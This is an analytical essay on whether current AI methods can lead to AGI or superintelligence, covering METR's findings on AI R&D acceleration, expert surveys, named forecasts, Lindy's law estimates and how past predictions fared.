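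The rising difficulty of research does not by itself stop the loop. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled some twenty times, so *d* was only about 0.2. It may be higher or lower for AI research.

The value of *e* depends on computing power as well as labour, because researchers have to run experiments. A thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips might produce only a few times as many results. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers it plausible that this would limit progress to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also show their advantage only in very large training runs. This would especially slow the search for a successor to the transformer,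 since a new design might look worse than a polished transformer in every experiment small enough to repeat often.

### How much AI research AI already does

The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

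Late gains from large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic could also explain the public part of the evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models went through a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and its coding agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's acceleration came a year later and looks much the same. METR also interviewed staff and examined internal data, which may rule out this explanation, but outsiders cannot check.

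Davidson assumes the report is accurate and asks what it implies for the loop. He concludes that better models add more research labour than he had thought, and that more research effort yields somewhat more progress. He changed his mind much less about whether labour can make up for limited computing power. He now considers an accelerating loop more likely, but says, "It could still go either way."

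OpenAI has been more open about its own work. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to Udinmwen, the agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models.

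METR asked models to design new tests of AI, one of the jobs they would need to do for independent research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures limit how much AI can speed up research, by more than one might expect. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual pace, research would go only five times as fast.

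A fivefold acceleration would still be enormous, and it would be enough for reading 3 if the only work left to humans were choosing the direction. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. So far, though, the measured gains come from building, testing and improving systems like today's. They are little evidence of whether AI can recognise a better foundation, which is the ability that matters if Byrnes is right about language models.

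### Many copies of a human-level system

Even if no single system ever became much smarter than a person, many systems together might amount to a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that a 10¹⁰-fold rise in effective compute would let developers run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Their definition compares an ASI with 20,000 experts who work for ten years, and far fewer copies could match that amount of work. A system that runs nonstop can work about 8,760 hours a year, over four times as many as a person in a full-time job. About 46,000 human-level copies, working at human speed, could therefore do those 200,000 person-years of work in one year.

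Running more copies of a model increases the amount of work done more easily than it makes the answers more reliable, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right about 98% of the time, but if they are identical and always agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Developers can reduce this problem by giving copies different training, information and roles. Extra copies also can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as waiting for a cell culture to grow.

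Copies could still pool what they learn far more fully than people in an organisation can, and human institutions achieved a great deal with much slower communication. If developers build a system with the full range of human abilities, including learning on the job and judging what is worth doing, the step from there to superintelligence looks smaller than the step from current systems to that point. Copying a system that lacks those abilities would increase its output but would not add the missing abilities.

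## What experts expect and how past predictions fared

Whether current methods can supply the missing abilities is partly a matter of judgement, so several organisations have surveyed AI researchers. Most surveys cover when AGI will arrive, but few cover which methods will produce it.

### Surveys about methods

The best-known exception is a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of those surveyed, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

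Probably far fewer than 475 people answered the AGI questions, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to comment on. Only 31% answered the questions about robots and bodies, and AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025) reports that 36% answered those on another topic. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 110 to 130 people, who may have had stronger opinions on AGI than the other respondents.

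The wording also groups together people who disagree. Someone who thought a transformer with continual learning would be enough and someone who wanted to abandon neural networks should both have answered "unlikely". The result is therefore fairly clear evidence that respondents doubted reading 1 (scaling the present recipe), but little evidence of what they thought about reading 2 (a descendant of it). Reasoning models were also new at the time of the survey, and some respondents may not have counted them as current.

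Answers to another question suggest that many respondents wanted large changes. Of those who chose the topic of reasoning, 62% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Half now looks too high, because in OpenAI's mathematical work of 2026, a neural network found the arguments and the symbolic program Lean mostly checked them.

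The "relatively broad consensus" that Genewein and colleagues describe is also an answer to reading 1, although they count retrieval and tools as part of the present recipe. Yet they say that AGI may be a decade away or less, because they expect researchers to add the missing parts. Doubting that scaling is enough, as most experts do, therefore doesn't imply thinking that AGI is far off.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Most of those with high estimates thought that improved language models would be enough, especially with human collaborators and tools such as Lean. Those with low estimates often said that the task needed "entirely new architectures". One expert cited the president of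 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems.

Fourteen months after the forecasts, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers. On this question, the people who expected improved language models to be enough were right. However, several forecasters gave low estimates because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought ruled out the early dates whatever AI could do.

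### Dates and definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May 2026 round. That round used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercial system must outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

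The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote 2050 alone, which leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Multiplying the chances for each date by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047, also assuming AGI exists before 2100.

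Strictly, the panellists were predicting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. An expert who was sure AGI was coming but expected colleagues to argue over the definition should have given a lower number. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its own account of one, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel is also broader than the word "experts" may suggest. In the round on Millennium problems, 63 of the 277 panellists were computer scientists, and the rest came from industry, economics and policy research.

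The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

Small changes in wording can move such dates by decades. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave an even chance within 45 years. When they asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the combined answers gave an even chance in about 120 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so at least one of these estimates does not reflect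 a settled belief.

Some people think AGI is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how the meaning of "AGI", once a technical term, has shifted. Much of the gap between estimates of 2026 and 2050 may therefore be a disagreement about what "AGI" means.

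In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This does not show how many expect current methods to reach superintelligence, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or job losses.

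### Named predictions

Prominent researchers have made more specific claims. In 2024, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wanted a "paradigm shift", and Astral Codex Ten gives his position as of May 2026. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, discuss the remaining obstacles in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

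| Who | Date | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | November 2026 | Training on text alone will never produce human-level AI | A human-level system trained only on text |
| Gary Marcus | May 2026 | AGI will combine ideas from deep learning with something else | AGI made only of trained networks |
| François Chollet | 2025 | AGI is about five years away, down from ten | No AGI by the early 2030s |
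| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | Scaling today's methods 100-fold would not transform AI; a system that learns like a person is 5 to 20 years away | AGI from scaling alone, or no such learner by 2045 |
| Steven Byrnes | March 2026 | Further training cannot turn a language model into a real continual learner | A language model that keeps mastering new fields for years |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI better than Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away, or much further | Strictly, nothing; its absence in 2028 would weaken the claim |
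| Yudkowsky and Soares | July 2025 | Obstacles may or may not remain, but researchers will probably overcome them | A stall of decades despite heavy investment |
| *For the Record* | Early 2023 | Deep learning, including future designs, will not be enough for superintelligence; the first superintelligence will contain none | A superintelligence built with deep learning; for the second claim, even a few such layers that process images |

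Only *For the Record* plainly answers no to both reading 1 and reading 2. A system trained on text, images and rewards could prove both LeCun and Amodei right, even though their views sound opposed. Sutskever and Chollet, two well-known doubters of pure scaling, expect AGI sooner than the median LEAP expert does. Sutskever's range begins in 2030, close to Chollet's date.

Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. Nobody can refute *For the Record* until a superintelligence exists, and its anonymous author gave no probabilities. One commenter asked for them and gave the stronger claim less than a 15% chance of being true. Byrnes's claim could be proved wrong much sooner, because a developer could try to build the system he thinks impossible.

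Nearly everyone in the table has a stake in the answer. The Obsolete Newsletter notes that AI executives need investors to believe that AGI is close. It adds that Sutskever's company had far less money than its rivals, so he benefited from the idea that scaling had stopped working. LeCun and Chollet have founded companies that pursue other methods. Since both optimists and sceptics have such interests, they are no reason to dismiss only one side.

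Old statements also circulate as if they were new. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated Chollet's complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI "by five to 10 years". Chollet said this in 2024, before reasoning models did well on his puzzles and he halved his own estimate.

### Whether a new paradigm means a long wait

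Many sceptics argue that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if AGI does need a new paradigm, it need not be far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

To derive his numbers, suppose that people are looking at a paradigm at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that is over, *u*, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *a* years have passed, the total life is *a*/*u*. It will last at least *t* more years if *a*/*u* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that *u* is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). Therefore

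chance of lasting at least *t* more years = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

The chance that the paradigm continues is 50% when *t* equals *a* and 75% when *t* equals *a*/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander makes the same calculation for deep learning. The table adds two other starting points from his list of landmarks, with 1957 standing for the 1950s.

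| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks (1957) | 69 years | 23 years | 69 years | 207 years |

The result depends more on the choice of row than on the formula. Alexander expects AGI to be a neural network because the brain is one, so he rules out the last row. Someone who agrees with *For the Record* would choose that row and would not get a 25% chance until 2049. The formula also gives a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer will take more than 27 years to arrive, the same as the chance that it will take less than three.

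The next paradigm might not be the one that AGI needs. If it had an even chance of being the right one, the chance of having the right paradigm within three years would fall from 25% to about 12%. Alexander replies that the number of researchers is growing unusually fast, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that major AI conferences are nine to ten times as large as in 2012. But if new ideas get harder to find, as they did in chip design, ten times as many researchers might only keep progress at its old pace.

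Alexander also claims that a new paradigm would start wherever language models stopped. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, and the computing power now exists. If progress stalled, he thinks AI companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and scaling would resume.

Something like this happened in 2024. The Obsolete Newsletter reports that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, disappointed some of the company's staff, and that Sutskever said gains from pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, and scores soon rose quickly again. But o1 was an easy switch, because developers could train an existing language model to reason. A system with a different learning rule might be unable to use any existing weights. Its developers could reuse the chips and much of the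 data, but not the years of small improvements that made transformers work well.

Backpropagation took much longer to succeed. Researchers could use it to train many-layered networks in the 1980s, but these networks did not take over computer vision until 2012, when there was enough data and computing power. The right idea was already available to anyone looking for a replacement in 1995, but they might well have rejected it. On the other hand, if Byrnes is right that the brain's algorithm needs far less computation, discovering it could push AI well past the point where language models stopped.

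Some of Alexander's readers on Astral Codex Ten objected that no amount of reinforcement learning can turn a system trained by imitation into a continual learner. This objection concerns which change AI needs, and Alexander's reasoning allows for a large one. He shows that needing a new paradigm does not imply a wait of decades, though he does not show that the wait will be short.

### How earlier predictions turned out

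Optimists have been making wrong predictions about AI for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. According to *For the Record*, some members of its forum expected AGI around 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", but by the stricter definitions it has not arrived. In 1998 Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of this century, which has seven years left.

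The sceptics' record is also mixed. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects arguments published from 1988 to 2019. Some of them describe an obstacle without claiming that current methods would fail, so overcoming a listed obstacle does not always refute a prediction. The last column compares some of the obstacles with what has happened since.

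| Argument | Made by | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks cannot systematically recombine what they know | Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988; Lake and Baroni, 2017 | Mostly overcome; Lake and Baroni trained a network to do it about as well as people in 2023 |
| They cannot handle the hierarchical structure of language | Marcus, 2018 | Overcome; small models learn grammar from 100 million words |
| They need more data than anyone can supply | Marcus, 2018 | Right that they need vast amounts; it has not stopped progress so far |
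| Their skills do not transfer to different tasks | Lake and colleagues, 2016; Marcus, 2018 | Partly true; some models solve the ARC puzzles but fail the ARC games |
| Open-ended question answering has resisted decades of work | Jordan, 2018 | Overcome |
| Skilled use of a robot arm has resisted decades of work | Brooks, 2018 | Much improved, but still unreliable |
| Some problems take centuries, and AI may be one | Brooks, 2018 | Undecided |

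In March 2022 Marcus published an article arguing that deep learning was "hitting a wall". His follow-up, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, marked most of that article's claims "still true". He was right that AI had not replaced radiologists and that nobody had a robot housekeeper, but wrong that self-driving cars still had no commercial rollout, because Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. Other claims, such as that networks make "stupid errors", are too vague to be proved wrong, since they could remain true of a system that did most human work.

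Unlike Simon, panels of forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 predictions from a 2022 tournament that could be settled by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had both expected slower progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, around 2050, but it did so in 2025.

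AI was already progressing faster than the LEAP panel expected while its 2026 survey was open. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks around 2030. Leading models can probably complete these already, since completing tasks that take a person a work week with 50% reliability implies completing roughly 10-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

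AI has beaten forecasts mainly in mathematics, coding and standard tests, where it can practise against a reliable score. Optimists have been wrong mainly about whole professions and physical work. LEAP's definition of AGI requires success in every non-physical occupation, so AGI will arrive only when AI succeeds in the last of them. Past underestimates therefore justify a large correction to forecasts about tests, but a much smaller one to the panels' forecasts about AGI.

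Forecasts also depend on the trends. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved its dates slightly earlier, uses a model whose original version relied on METR's time horizons. Panellists read the same charts. When experts and trend lines agree, it is partly because they use the same data, so the two should not count as separate pieces of evidence.
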